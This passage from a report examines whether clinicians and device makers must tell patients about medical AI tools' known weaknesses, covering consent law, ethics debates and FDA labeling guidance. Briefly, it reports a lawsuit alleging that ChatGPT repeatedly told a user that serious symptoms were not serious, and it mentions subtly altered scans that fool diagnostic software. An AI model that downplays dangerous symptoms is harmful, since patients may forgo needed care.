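One objection is that patients would want to know if a doctor had picked a drug by consulting a Magic 8-Ball, and an opaque algorithm might seem no better. Cohen answers that doctors also prescribe aspirin without being able to explain how it works, but they have good grounds for believing that it does, which nobody has for the Magic 8-Ball. On this view, the important question is whether the doctor has sound reasons to trust the tool, such as clinical trials or regulatory review. Weaknesses therefore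 matter more than Cohen's overall conclusion might suggest, because a documented weakness can remove those reasons for a particular patient.

Cohen then considers cases about a physician's inexperience. In *Johnson v. Kokemoor*, a patient became quadriplegic after aneurysm surgery, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that the surgeon's limited experience with the operation was material. AI can allow a general practitioner to do a specialist's work, so a patient might argue that the doctor was unqualified without it. But this analogy rests on a minority rule, because most courts have rejected claims like Johnson's on the theory that only facts about the procedure itself are material.

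The cases on substitute surgeons offer more support. In *Perna v. Pirozzi*, New Jersey's highest court allowed a patient to sue after two colleagues of the urologist he had requested performed his operation. In *Hurley v. Kirk*, Oklahoma's highest court held that a doctor needs the patient's consent before letting a non-doctor perform significant parts of an operation. The comparison with AI is strongest when a doctor adopts the software's answer automatically, because the software has then more or less taken the doctor's place. It is weaker when the doctor weighs the answer against other evidence. Patients also have stronger expectations about who will operate on them than about who will help diagnose them.

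Financial conflicts of interest are a weaker analogy. In *Moore v. Regents of California*, a doctor removed a patient's spleen without saying that he planned to develop a cell line from it. The California Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose personal interests, unrelated to the patient's health, that may affect their judgment. AI also affects a doctor's judgment, but hospitals usually adopt it to improve care. The analogy is stronger if a hospital chose a tool because it recommends cheaper treatment.

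Cohen concludes that existing law does not support a general duty to disclose the use of AI. A patient's claim would be more plausible if the doctor misled them when asked, if the AI effectively made the decision, if its purpose conflicted with the patient's interests, or if the doctor had no good reason to trust it. Even then, Cohen thinks the patient could easily lose.

That analysis dates from a time when few doctors used AI, but legal opinion has changed little since. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, says that current doctrine does not necessarily impose a duty to disclose in most cases. She makes exceptions for cases where a patient asks directly or where the AI tool's role is material to a surgical or treatment decision. The first exception helps few people, since patients who don't know that a tool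 exists are unlikely to ask about it. The second could apply to many more cases as doctors give these tools more influence.

*Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a 2026 Note in the *Michigan Law Review*, takes the opposite view, arguing that AI's part in a diagnosis is itself a material fact under *Canterbury*. It reasons that courts already care who makes a medical decision when one surgeon is substituted for another or a hospital outsources the reading of a scan. The Note would require doctors to acknowledge AI once it plays a meaningful part in the judgment. This argument relies on the more promising of Cohen's analogies, but the rule would mainly tell patients that AI was used. It would not have told the woman with the spot about the tool's weakness on the scalp.

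### Three undisclosed facts

A hypothetical operation shows how the tests apply to different kinds of information. A man's prostate biopsy is borderline. AI software reads his MRI scan and rates the tumor as aggressive, so his surgeon recommends removing the prostate instead of monitoring the tumor. She explains the usual risks, including incontinence. The operation leaves him incontinent, and a pathologist then finds that the tumor was slow-growing. The surgeon had not told him that she used AI, that the tool was less accurate for Black men like him, or that nobody had tested it on the hospital's scanners.

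Knowing only that **AI was used** gives the man no reason to think the recommendation is more likely to be wrong. The software might have made it more reliable. Doctors also use many other decision aids without mentioning them, as Michelle Mello and her colleagues point out in a *JAMA* article summarized in Stanford Law School's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025). His own strong aversion to AI would probably not help him in a US court, because an undisclosed fact must matter to a reasonable patient. It might help him in Britain if he had told the surgeon about it, because *Montgomery* also protects the particular patient's concerns.

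**The tool is less accurate for his group.** Suppose 10% of the tool's "aggressive" ratings are wrong overall, but 30% are wrong for Black men. This raises the man's own chance of an unnecessary operation with permanent effects, so it is much closer to the risks and benefits that courts already expect doctors to discuss. Cohen compares such a disclosure to offering a dying patient a drug that has worked against a different cancer, where the doctor has some reason to hope it will work but less evidence than usual.

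The size of the gap and the harm at stake both matter. A rise from 10% to 11% would probably not be material to a decision about surgery. For the woman with the spot, the chance of cancer after a "low risk" result was only 0.9%, but a missed melanoma can kill and a biopsy is a minor procedure. A reasonable patient could well attach significance to that.

The doctor's knowledge matters too, because *Canterbury* judges doctors by what they could reasonably foresee. Cohen doubts that an ordinary physician could have known about the racial bias in the risk score before Obermeyer and colleagues exposed it. But the maker published the tool's gap on the scalp, so the family doctor who skimmed the test report would find it hard to say that he couldn't have known about it.

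**Nobody tested the tool on this hospital's scanners.** No one has measured a higher risk here, so the surgeon would be disclosing a lack of evidence. That still matters to the man's decision, because models can become much less accurate at new hospitals. Zech and colleagues found this with models that detect pneumonia, so good results elsewhere give the surgeon weaker grounds for trusting the tool here. In Cohen's terms, the surgeon may not have enough reason to trust the AI.

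Two of the cases Cohen cites concern unfamiliar equipment. In *DeGennaro v. Tandon*, a Connecticut court held that a reasonable patient would have wanted to know that her dentist was using unfamiliar equipment in an office that wasn't ready to open. In *Nguyen v. IHC Medical Services*, a Utah hospital used a ventilator it had received for a sales demonstration. The machine failed while staff were moving a child, who died soon afterward. The court held that a hospital should have its own duty to obtain consent when it authorizes unfamiliar equipment. That duty would suit AI well, because the hospital is more likely than the surgeon to know what testing has been done. But *Nguyen* has had little influence, and a hospital could argue that it can't warn patients every time its equipment differs from the equipment used in a trial.

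This reasoning applies mainly where courts use the patient standard. Under the physician standard, the man would need evidence that reasonable surgeons disclose such facts, and custom is unsettled. *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?* (Bruce, 2026) reports that health leaders were still debating in September 2026 whether to tell patients that AI is used at all. Professional advice may be ahead of practice. *Artificial Intelligence and Informed Consent*, written by Cascella for the malpractice insurer MedPro, suggests that doctors who discuss AI should cover its predictive accuracy, risks and alternatives. If enough doctors followed that advice, courts could eventually hold other doctors to it.

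### Why causation would defeat many claims

Many claims fail because the undisclosed risk never occurred. The man's claim doesn't have this problem, because the rating was wrong and he had an operation he didn't need. If the tumor had been aggressive, he would have had no claim about the rating, however little the surgeon had told him.

He must next show that a prudent person would have decided differently. This is very difficult if the only missing fact was that the surgeon used AI, since most people who trust a surgeon's recommendation would probably still accept it. A 30% error rate gives him a better argument, because a prudent person might well have delayed the operation and asked a radiologist to read the scan. But the surgeon could reply that radiologists make as many mistakes with borderline tumors, so a second reading might have led to the same operation. Even if a tool is less accurate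 for one group than for others, it can still be more accurate for that group than the available doctors.

The man would have trouble showing that his injury resulted from not being told that the tool was untested on the hospital's scanners. The tool also gives some wrong ratings on scanners that the maker has tested, so his rating might have been wrong on one of those too. To show that the scanner was probably responsible, he would need to know how often the tool fails at this hospital, which nobody has measured. The hospital's failure to test the tool would therefore make the fact more worth disclosing but the claim harder to prove.

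A doctor's reasons for staying silent could change the result, as they did in *Montgomery*. If the surgeon admitted that she never mentions the tool's error rate because patients would then refuse surgery, the plaintiff would have evidence that disclosure affects patients' decisions. Most plaintiffs lack such evidence.

Cohen expects these requirements to prevent liability in most cases, but notes that even a remote threat of a lawsuit has often led doctors to change how they practice. Gerke and Simon (2025) argue in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences* that doctors who don't have to disclose a tool's risks have less incentive to learn about them. They may then be unable to answer a patient who asks.

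### The lawsuits so far

As of early December 2026, no US or UK court appears to have decided whether informed consent requires a doctor to disclose an AI tool's known limits. No patient seems to have a claim pending on that ground either, though a complaint in a local court could easily go unnoticed. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* finds little case law even on the basic questions of duty and causation in injuries involving AI.

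The lawsuits that do mention AI and consent are about recording. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*, a San Diego man who sued in November 2025 says he learned from his medical notes that a clinic had recorded his visit with an AI note-writing tool. Ars Technica's *Californians sue over AI tool that records doctor visits* (2026) describes a similar class action against Sutter Health and MemorialCare. These plaintiffs object that they did not agree to be recorded, which is a matter of privacy law, so a ruling in their favor would not establish that a clinic must tell patients how often the tool invents things.

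Note-writing tools are a poor test of the medical doctrine. Gerke and Simon observe that informed consent usually covers a procedure or treatment, and that a tool which only drafts notes is neither and plays no part in the doctor's decision. But a symptom invented by the tool could still mislead the next doctor who reads the record.

A suit against the Mayo Clinic is more directly about hidden weaknesses. MPR News' *Lawsuit alleges Mayo Clinic cuts corners with AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiff alleges the team behind a digital assistant misdescribed its results and deleted unfavorable ones. But she is a whistleblower, and the court doesn't have to decide what Mayo owed its patients.

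### Patients who consult a chatbot

Informed consent law barely applies when someone asks a chatbot about her symptoms and acts on the answer. The *Canterbury* court based the duty to disclose on patients' trust in their physicians and on the physician's need for permission to treat them. In this case no physician is involved, and nobody asks for her consent to treatment. She may depend on the chatbot as heavily as other patients depend on a doctor, but this part of the law protects her less.

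People who say a chatbot injured them have therefore turned to other claims. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* describes *Winters v. OpenAI*, which a former pastor filed in California in July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT diagnosed him with a nervous system disorder and repeatedly told him symptoms such as dizziness and groin tenderness were not serious. He later had a nearly fatal blood clot in his lungs. The law firm lists defective design, failure to warn and the unauthorized practice of medicine among his claims, but not lack of informed consent. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice* (2026) excerpts a CBS News report in which an OpenAI spokesman replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care.

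The failure-to-warn claim is the closest substitute for a consent claim, because it depends on whether a company told users about a danger it knew of. Winters alleges that OpenAI had acknowledged the risk of emotional over-reliance in its published documentation before he was injured, and that the chatbot's safety disclaimers became less frequent as he kept using it. If he wins on that claim, product liability law may require chatbot makers to warn users about known failure modes. The unlicensed-practice claim is more radical. If a court decided that a chatbot had practiced medicine, later plaintiffs could argue that its maker also owed them a doctor's duty to disclose, but they would still have to identify a treatment that required their consent.

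## Do clinicians have a moral duty to tell patients about an AI tool's weaknesses?

Doctors can have a moral duty to warn a patient even when the law gives her no claim. The woman with the spot on her scalp could hardly sue over consent, because the family doctor proposed no treatment. But doctors also give warnings that have nothing to do with consent. A doctor who prescribes a sedative seldom asks for formal consent, but should still warn the patient that driving after taking it is dangerous.

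Most ethicists who write about medical AI think clinicians must at least tell patients when they use it. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, examines four arguments for that duty and rejects them all. In an interview for AITEC Podcast's *When Your Doctor Uses AI*, he agrees that there are many reasons why telling patients would be good. He denies only that a clinician who says nothing has done something wrong. He limits the argument to software that advises a clinician and does not keep learning after approval.

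Hatherley mainly argues against a duty to tell patients that AI is being used. His objections are much less convincing when a doctor knows the tool has a documented weakness that affects the patient they are treating.

### The argument from risk

The argument from risk is that patients are entitled to decide whether to accept substantial risks to their health, and medical AI creates such risks, so clinicians must tell patients about the AI and its dangers.

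A risk's severity matters as well as its likelihood, as in consent law. Since 2020, philosophers have argued for disclosure by pointing to three risks that even the best opaque systems carry. One is a cyberattack in which someone changes a scan too subtly for a person to notice, causing the software to call a harmless growth malignant. Because the attacker doesn't have to touch the software, defenders of disclosure treat the vulnerability as part of the procedure, like the risk of bleeding in surgery, rather than as an outside crime that no doctor could be expected to mention.

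Bias is another weakness, and nobody can look inside an opaque model to see whether it affected a particular result. Patients may also assume that a machine is free of human prejudice, and a doctor who says nothing leaves them with that false belief.

The last is a mismatch between the patient and an assumption hidden in the model. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described models that predicted which patients with pneumonia would die. The models rated those with asthma as being at lower risk. In the training data these patients did die less often, but only because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A doctor who relied on the score to send an asthmatic patient home would withhold the treatment that had made the score accurate.

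Hatherley replies that some of these dangers are exaggerated. Criminals are more likely to alter scans for insurance fraud than to hurt patients, and simple detectors catch nearly all altered images. Ransomware has already shut down operating theaters, yet nobody asks surgeons to warn patients about it. This is a good answer on cyberattacks, but it does not help the family doctor, whose device missed four in ten scalp melanomas in the maker's own tests.

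Hatherley also sees a double standard, because clinicians have biases about race, sex and class that nobody expects them to disclose before an examination. Defenders of disclosure answer that people defer too readily to machines, which makes a machine's bias more dangerous. Hatherley points to research in which experts rejected an algorithm's advice in favor of their own judgment. The dispute is unresolved, and Hatherley told the AITEC Podcast that he had not seen a study that measured human and algorithmic bias in a comparable way.

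The comparison with human bias is less apt once someone has measured the tool's weakness. A doctor usually can't tell a patient how much less accurate he is with people like her, because nobody has tested him. When clinicians know that a test works less well for some people, they often say so. US mammography clinics tell women with dense breasts that dense tissue makes cancer harder to see. Treating AI like other medical tests would therefore support telling the woman about the scalp.

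Hatherley's remaining objection is that makers should repair a risky tool, or hospitals should stop using it, before anyone asks patients to accept its risks. This objection applies fully to documented weaknesses.

### Rights, materiality and autonomy

The argument from rights comes from the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm. They hold that patients have a right to act on rational concerns about the future, such as the fear that a few companies will monopolize diagnosis. From this they derive a right to refuse any diagnosis that involves AI. Since patients can't refuse something they don't know about, clinicians must disclose when AI is involved.

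Hatherley objects that this would give patients a right to refuse almost anything. Many patients have reasonable concerns about managed care, in which insurers limit the treatments they cover, but they have no right to be treated outside it. The right would also become impractical as manufacturers build AI into X-ray and heart-tracing machines, because hospitals would have to maintain a second set of machines without AI.

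The woman with the spot doesn't need such a broad right. Her concern is about her own scalp, and the alternative is an ordinary referral. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* draws a similar distinction for language models. A patient has a more defensible reason to refuse if she doubts that anyone has validated the model in people like her than if she claims a right to forbid any technology that helps a clinician think.

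The argument from materiality rests on the legal idea that doctors must disclose whatever is material to a patient's decision. Jessica Findley and colleagues add that a fact is probably material if knowing it would change many patients' decisions. They think the use of AI is such a fact, because people tend to distrust algorithms even when the algorithms are more accurate.

Hatherley has four objections. First, he repeats Cohen's point that doctors don't list the lectures and journal articles behind their advice. Second, he argues that what doctors owe patients can't depend on how patients would react, because gay doctors in a homophobic society would then have to reveal their sexuality. Third, the research on distrust tested people who had to rely on an algorithm themselves, not patients whose doctor had consulted one. Fourth, if the distrust is irrational, a reasonable patient would not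 share it. Stanford Law School reports that surveys find most US adults would be uncomfortable with a doctor who relied on AI, though discomfort is not the same as refusing treatment.

All four objections concern attitudes to AI in general. A documented weakness, unlike a doctor's sexuality, changes the chance that a patient's result is wrong, so it matters even to a patient who loves technology. The comparison with journal articles also fails here, because a doctor who knew that a dosing table came entirely from studies of adults ought to mention that to the parents of a sick child.

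According to the argument from autonomy, doctors should make decisions with patients and in line with the patients' values. AI can interfere with this because it has built-in priorities and nobody can fully explain its reasoning. For example, IBM's Watson for Oncology favored treatments that extend life over those that preserve its quality. DreaMed Advisor Pro, which recommends insulin doses, aims for tight control of blood sugar, although some patients would accept looser control to avoid dangerous lows.

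Hatherley answers that such software only advises, and that textbooks have priorities built in too. He adds that if a doctor can't explain a tool's reasoning, telling the patient about the tool won't make it any clearer. He is right about that, and it is a good reason to doubt the value of telling patients that a tool was used. But his point about built-in priorities is reassuring only if the doctor knows what they are and discusses the options responsibly. With the insulin software, the doctor would need to tell the patient that the recommended dose aims for tight blood sugar control and ask whether she would prefer fewer episodes of low blood sugar.

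The doctor could have that conversation without mentioning software. He could tell the woman, "I'm less sure about spots on the scalp, so I'd like a dermatologist to see this." She wouldn't know that a computer was involved, but she would have what she needed to protect herself. If there is a moral duty here, it is mainly not to leave her more confident in the result than the evidence allows.

### The framework of Mello, Char and Xu

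A hospital may use dozens of AI tools, so its doctors can't discuss every one with every patient. In *JAMA* in 2025, Mello, Char and Xu proposed that hospitals decide which tools to tell patients about by considering two things. The first is the risk of physical harm, given how likely a clinician is to catch an error before it reaches the patient. The second is the patient's ability to act on the information, either by refusing the tool or by changing her own behavior. According to *Consent All the Way Down*, a critical commentary from Stanford Law School, their rule is that the hospital should ask for consent if both are high, give notice if one is high, and do neither if both are low.

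For the consent level, the *JAMA* article includes a sample form for a note-writing tool. Its examples of notice include AI-drafted emails to patients. A patient who knows that AI drafted an email may be more likely to question something odd in it. If a daughter knows that AI wrote the nursing summary about her mother, she may check it and alert the next nurse. UC San Diego Health already gives this kind of notice. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?*, its AI-drafted messages state that software generated part of the text and name the physician who reviewed it. A hospital that uses AI to choose its hand sanitizer supplier, an example from Bioethics Today's *Challenges in Pursuing AI Transparency*, would presumably not need to tell patients.

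Mello and her colleagues worry that telling patients more would often do harm. Hospital patients already struggle to absorb what staff tell them. Some may also lose trust in good care or refuse a tool that would have helped them. One study they cite found that patients rated AI-drafted messages as more empathetic than doctors' own, but rated them lower once they knew about the AI. The Greenwall Foundation notes that, as a partial remedy, Mello's group wants hospitals to be open, as organizations, about their use of AI and to involve patients in overseeing it.

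The framework says little about weaknesses. Mello, in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of slides for health professionals, lists six things to disclose:

- that the hospital is using an AI tool
- what the tool does
- roughly how it works, including the clinician's role
- why the hospital believes it improves care
- how the hospital monitors its performance, including in subgroups
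- any choice the patient has about it

A hospital could follow this list exactly and tell the woman that it monitors the device's accuracy, but not that the device often misses melanomas on the scalp. Mello does advise hospitals to ask developers what a tool did "not so well" in testing and which problems users should look out for, but that advice is about training staff.

The two factors work better when a hospital applies them to each weakness instead of to the tool as a whole. The tool's weakness on the scalp raises this woman's risk, and she can respond by seeing a dermatologist. Neither reason for telling her applies to a man with a spot on his back. A clinician using the same device could therefore need to warn one patient but not another.

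Some patients can do nothing with a warning. Mello describes a fictional Mr. Park, who is recovering from surgery in a hospital that uses AI to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software checks 60 factors in his record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse if it puts his risk at 25% or more. His other conditions and the operation have made his baseline vital signs unusual, so the software sends no alert, and he dies. It would have been pointless to tell Mr. Park that the tool worked less well for patients like him, since a man who is becoming septic can't monitor himself. His nurse needed the warning, because she could have watched him more closely.

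*Consent All the Way Down* criticizes the framework on three grounds. The framework relies on clinicians to catch errors, although by its own account they often trust the software too much or don't know its weaknesses. It assumes that patients are too overloaded to hear about most tools but relies on the daughter to proofread a nursing note. And it requires hospitals to make risk assessments that many can't carry out. In a 2025 survey that the commentary cites, only 8% of healthcare organizations were very confident they could identify emerging AI risks. Hospitals also have an incentive to rate their tools as safe, since saying nothing takes the least work.

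The second criticism is a little unfair, because someone who would ignore thirty notices may still act on one. The third is the most serious for known weaknesses, because a hospital that never checks its tools will know of none to tell patients about, and this framework would seem to justify its silence.

Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, start from the opposite default. They interviewed 20 members of patient advisory councils in a New Jersey hospital network and propose that patients should always have access to at least a written notice, possibly on a website. Riskier tools would require the patient's agreement, and the riskiest full informed consent. They argue that some people value knowing about AI even when they can't refuse it, and that withholding the information for patients' own good is paternalistic.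 The sample was small, overwhelmingly white and highly educated, so it is weak evidence about patients in general, but the charge of paternalism doesn't depend on it. A website notice wouldn't overload anyone, though it probably wouldn't reach the woman with the spot either.

### Does disclosure shift responsibility to patients?

Hatherley warns that a duty to disclose could hurt the patients it is meant to protect. Hospitals and developers could use disclosure to protect themselves from blame. They would tell a patient that the tool is sometimes biased, get her agreement, and after a bad result remind her that she had accepted the risk. In the AITEC Podcast interview, he compares this to the terms and conditions that people accept without reading.

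Some defenders of disclosure give Hatherley grounds for concern by accepting that a patient who validly consents takes on the risk of AI bias and has no legitimate complaint if it harms her, provided that the doctor met professional standards. They see this as a reason to disclose, since nobody should have to bear a risk without knowing about it, while Hatherley takes it as a reason to put the burden back on the people who built and chose the tool.

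Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, explain that consent can properly settle a choice that depends on a patient's preferences, such as whether to talk to a mental health chatbot before seeing a therapist. But it can't make up for poor evidence behind a sepsis alert, which runs in the background for everyone and which patients usually can't switch off. If a doctor has good reason to think a tool is faulty, getting the patient's consent doesn't make it ethical to use.

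This conflicts with part of the proposal by Stein and colleagues, who would require consent for less reliable systems. Their rule makes sense for a tool that is useful but fallible, much as surgeons ask for consent to a risky operation that is still worth doing. But Spector-Bagdady and London are right that the hospital shouldn't offer a tool that lacks adequate evidence.

The worry that disclosure shifts responsibility is therefore a good reason not to treat it as a waiver, but a poor reason to stay silent. Surgeons tell patients about the risk of infection, and hospitals still have to sterilize the instruments. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review, says that patients should be told about a system's important limitations and stresses that consent is not a liability waiver. Silence can protect a hospital even better than a signed form, because a patient who never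 learns that the tool was weak has no reason to complain. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* argues for telling patients that AI contributed to a scan because they can then more easily ask questions, seek a second opinion and report errors that would otherwise go unnoticed.

How a doctor discloses a device's weakness affects who has to decide what to do about it. If he says, "This device is less accurate on the scalp. Do you still want me to use it?", he asks the patient to make a technical judgment that he is better placed to make. If he says, "This device is less accurate on the scalp, so I'm referring you," she learns the same fact, but he remains responsible for the judgment.

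### When to repair or restrict a tool instead

Discussing his objection about repair in the AITEC Podcast interview, Hatherley says defenders of disclosure must identify problems that are serious enough to disclose but not so serious that nobody should use the tool. Perhaps few weaknesses that affect all patients equally fit that description. Weaknesses that affect only some patients fit it much more easily, because a device can be well worth using on most of the body and still be of doubtful value on the scalp.

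If a weakness can be fixed quickly and reliably, fixing it should come before warning patients about it. When surgeons' ink caused false alarms in the European skin-cancer tool, cropping the ink out of the pictures largely solved the problem. Leaving the ink in and warning patients about it would make no sense. Hatherley lists other measures, such as audits for bias, continued monitoring, and "silent" testing, in which a hospital runs a tool on its own patients before anyone uses the results in their care.

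But repairs take time, and some fail at new hospitals, as Yang and colleagues found with corrections for bias. The family doctor can't retrain his device. Even if the maker has a duty to fix it, he still has to decide what to say to the patients he sees before then.

He can, however, stop using the device on scalps. Whether he should depends on what those patients would get instead. Suppose that 20 patients have melanomas on the scalp and that he relies entirely on the device, which misses 8 of them. If he would miss only 6 by eye, he should stop using it on scalps, and he would then have no device result to warn patients about. If he would miss 10 by eye, the device helps these patients despite its weakness, so he should keep using it, tell them about its limits and refer the doubtful cases. A full comparison would also count false alarms. He can find the device's miss rate in the maker's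 report, but he probably doesn't know his own.

Withholding a tool from a group of people can also harm them. If a hospital stopped using the prostate software for Black men because it is less accurate for them, they might get a slower or worse reading, and the maker would have less reason to improve the product. The restriction is fair only if the hospital offers them something at least as good, such as a prompt reading by a specialist radiologist.

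Even when a tool is better than any alternative, some patients will need to know about its weakness. Suppose no radiologist could do better than the software that is wrong in 30% of its "aggressive" ratings for Black men. The hospital would then have no reason to stop using it, and the maker might be unable to fix it. The man with the borderline biopsy would still have to choose between surgery, which may leave him incontinent, and monitoring, which may let a dangerous cancer grow. How much a 30% chance of error matters depends on which outcome he fears more, and the surgeon can't decide that for him.

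## What must a product's label say about its limits?

The surgeon can tell the man about the 30% error rate only if she knows it, and she would normally have to learn it from the software's maker. Labeling rules determine how much the maker has to write down. Labeling is the written information that must accompany a medical device, including on-screen instructions. In the United States, makers must give directions for safe use, but the Food and Drug Administration's detailed list of what an AI device's labeling should contain is only a draft. Until December 28, 2026, a separate federal rule also requires vendors of health-record software to describe the predictive tools in it. European law requires more, although its AI-specific part does not yet apply to medical devices.

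### The FDA's draft guidance

US regulations require every kind of medical device to have labeling that would let a layperson use it safely or, if it is a prescription device, would let a licensed practitioner do so. In January 2025, FDA proposed how makers of AI products could comply with these regulations. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) lists 14 kinds of information for the labeling, starting with a statement that the device uses AI.

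The tenth item is the most important for known failure modes. Under it, makers should describe "all known limitations" of the device and its model, including those too minor for a formal warning. The FDA's example is a model whose training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. A doctor would want to know this if the model suggested a diagnosis of the rare form. For the family doctor's skin device, this item would clearly cover the lower detection rate on the scalp.

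A maker that tests very little will have few known limitations to list. The draft partly addresses this by recommending results for "important subgroups", generally by sex, age, race, ethnicity and severity of disease, and also by location and equipment. The phrase is broad enough to include parts of the body, but they are not among the examples. A maker that followed only the examples could test the device carefully without calculating a figure for the scalp.

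The FDA also wants a confidence interval with every performance figure, which matters most for small groups. If the maker's 60% figure came from a test in which the device flagged 3 of 5 melanomas on the scalp, the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) would be about 23% to 88%, so the device might be almost as good there as elsewhere, or far worse. If it had flagged 120 of 200, the interval would be 53% to 67%. The doctor could warn patients about the second result with some confidence, but after the first he could say only that the maker had barely tested the device on scalps.

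Some devices let a hospital choose the alarm threshold. Their labeling should give the results at each setting, including the subgroup results, and explain how users can tell which setting is active. Otherwise a doctor might quote the sensitivity of a setting the hospital isn't using.

The draft also covers the model's data, including its sources, the study sites, and the number of patients and their demographics. The maker should also explain how it decided the right answer for each case. That explanation could have revealed that the risk score Obermeyer and colleagues studied was trained to predict health care costs. A hospital's specialists might have seen the problem, though a patient probably wouldn't have.

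A maker that intends a device for patients or caregivers should write separate material for them, at a suitable reading level, about the device's risks and limitations. The FDA counts patients as users if they operate the device, interpret its result or make decisions based on it, even when someone else is the main operator. On a broad reading, this might include the woman with the spot, since the "low risk" rating influenced the advice she acted on. The maker would probably reply that it intended the device for doctors. The recommendation applies much more clearly to an app that people use at home to check their own moles. A maker that provides no patient material is supposed to tell the FDA how patients will understand the device without it.

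Labeling that covers 14 kinds of information could easily become another document that busy doctors skim. One of the two remedies the FDA suggests is a voluntary model card, which makers can adapt to their product. The draft includes a basic format for users and healthcare providers, with a summary of the device's intended use, its intended users and the evidence that it is safe and effective. It also includes a completed card inside a sample of the summary that makers file for the most common clearance route. The FDA publishes those summaries, so if a maker followed the sample, patients could read the card too.

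The other remedy is to tell users about a risk when they need to know it, and the FDA notes that makers can do this with on-screen text or alerts. The skin device could ask where the spot is and show the scalp figure whenever the doctor selects "scalp", which would come close to a case-level warning.

The document is a nonbinding draft. The FDA explains that "should" means a recommendation, and a maker can use any other approach that satisfies the underlying law. The FDA does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026, almost two years after the draft. The draft probably still has some influence, because the FDA reviews a device's proposed labeling before authorizing it, and a company that wants a quick decision has a reason to include what the FDA recommends.

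### What manufacturers publish

The published summaries give some idea of how far makers are from this standard. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) reviewed the summaries of 903 devices and found a clinical performance study for 505 of them. Of those 505, 145 (28.7%) had data by sex and 117 (23.2%) addressed age groups, which is 16% and 13% of all 903 devices.

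Two other reviews from 2025 found similar gaps. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* covered 691 devices cleared by July 2023. It found no demographic information in 95.5% of the summaries and no training sample size in 53.3%. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* scored 1,012 summaries on 17 features, such as the source of the data and the accuracy of the model. The average score was 3.3. Summaries published after the FDA and its foreign counterparts issued principles for good practice in 2021 scored only 0.88 points higher.

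A patient looking up a device usually has only the summary, and for most devices she can't tell from it whether the software works as well for women as for men. The counts don't show that the devices work badly for the missing groups, or even that nobody tested the devices on those groups. A maker may have put the results in a manual that only customers receive, and most of the devices predate the 2025 draft.

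### Software that needs no device label

These labeling duties don't apply to software that is not legally a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law, exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyze medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline. It must give its recommendations to a health professional. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so as not to rely mainly on the software. The skin device fails the first condition because it analyzes a photograph. A language-model adviser that shows a doctor the published evidence for a treatment could meet all four.

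The FDA loosened its interpretation of these conditions in January 2026. Its earlier guidance generally called for exempt software to offer a choice of recommendations. The revised guidance says the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions.

The fourth condition produces some disclosure. The FDA advises makers of exempt software to describe its methods, data and validation in plain language so that doctors can check a recommendation. But the agency doesn't review that description before the product goes on sale, so a hospital has only the maker's word that it is complete.

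Software that advises patients does not qualify for this exemption because its recommendations don't go to a professional. Makers of consumer chatbots instead rely on the definition of a device, which covers only products their makers intend for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease. A company that says its chatbot does not diagnose has a good argument that it is not selling a device, even if many people ask the chatbot about their symptoms. As a result, the woman might get less information about a chatbot's known failures than her doctor gets about a device, even though she has no one to check the chatbot's answer.

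The FDA also revised its guidance on wellness products in January 2026. The agency does not apply device requirements to low-risk products that only encourage a healthy lifestyle. The revision extends this policy to some wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure without piercing the skin, as long as the maker doesn't promote them for diagnosis or treatment. A watch that reads too low on some people's wrists could therefore reach the market without a label that mentions the error.

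### Proposals for generative AI

Generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, fits poorly into a system built around a fixed product with a fixed label. On August 18, 2026, the FDA's device center published a discussion paper about how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The FDA took comments until October 19.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes judging risk on two axes. The first is what the software does, with four levels: giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, taking an action under a health professional's supervision, and acting on its own. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong answer. A chatbot that explains what melanoma is would be at the low end of the first axis. If it told the woman to leave the spot alone, it would be directing an action, and the consequences could be severe.

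The two axes do not by themselves distinguish patients from doctors. A doctor who receives bad advice can look at the scalp again or order a biopsy, whereas a patient may do nothing further. The FDA could account for this difference when it judges how likely an error is to cause harm, since it would have to consider who is likely to notice the error. It would also have to decide whether the patient material in its 2025 draft is enough for a product that writes a new answer each time.

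The FDA's approach to testing resembles the way doctors qualify. A device would first go through standard tests of its knowledge and safety. The maker would then confirm the results clinically, for example by running the device silently on real cases or having it talk to people trained to act as patients. Lenz notes that standard tests may miss problems in how people use a device, and Bean and colleagues found such problems with chatbots. If the FDA required clinical tests with users, a label could report how well people do with the device.

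Lenz also lists periodic reevaluation and public reporting among the features of a medical career that the FDA used as a model. Public reporting could help keep warnings current, since a maker might publish new results with each software update. So far this is only an idea in a paper that is not even draft guidance.

Another proposal concerns foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a foundation model's developer could voluntarily file information with the FDA, such as a model card. A device maker could then cite that file in its own application if the developer agreed. This would help the FDA's reviewers, but the developer would not have to show the card to hospitals or patients.

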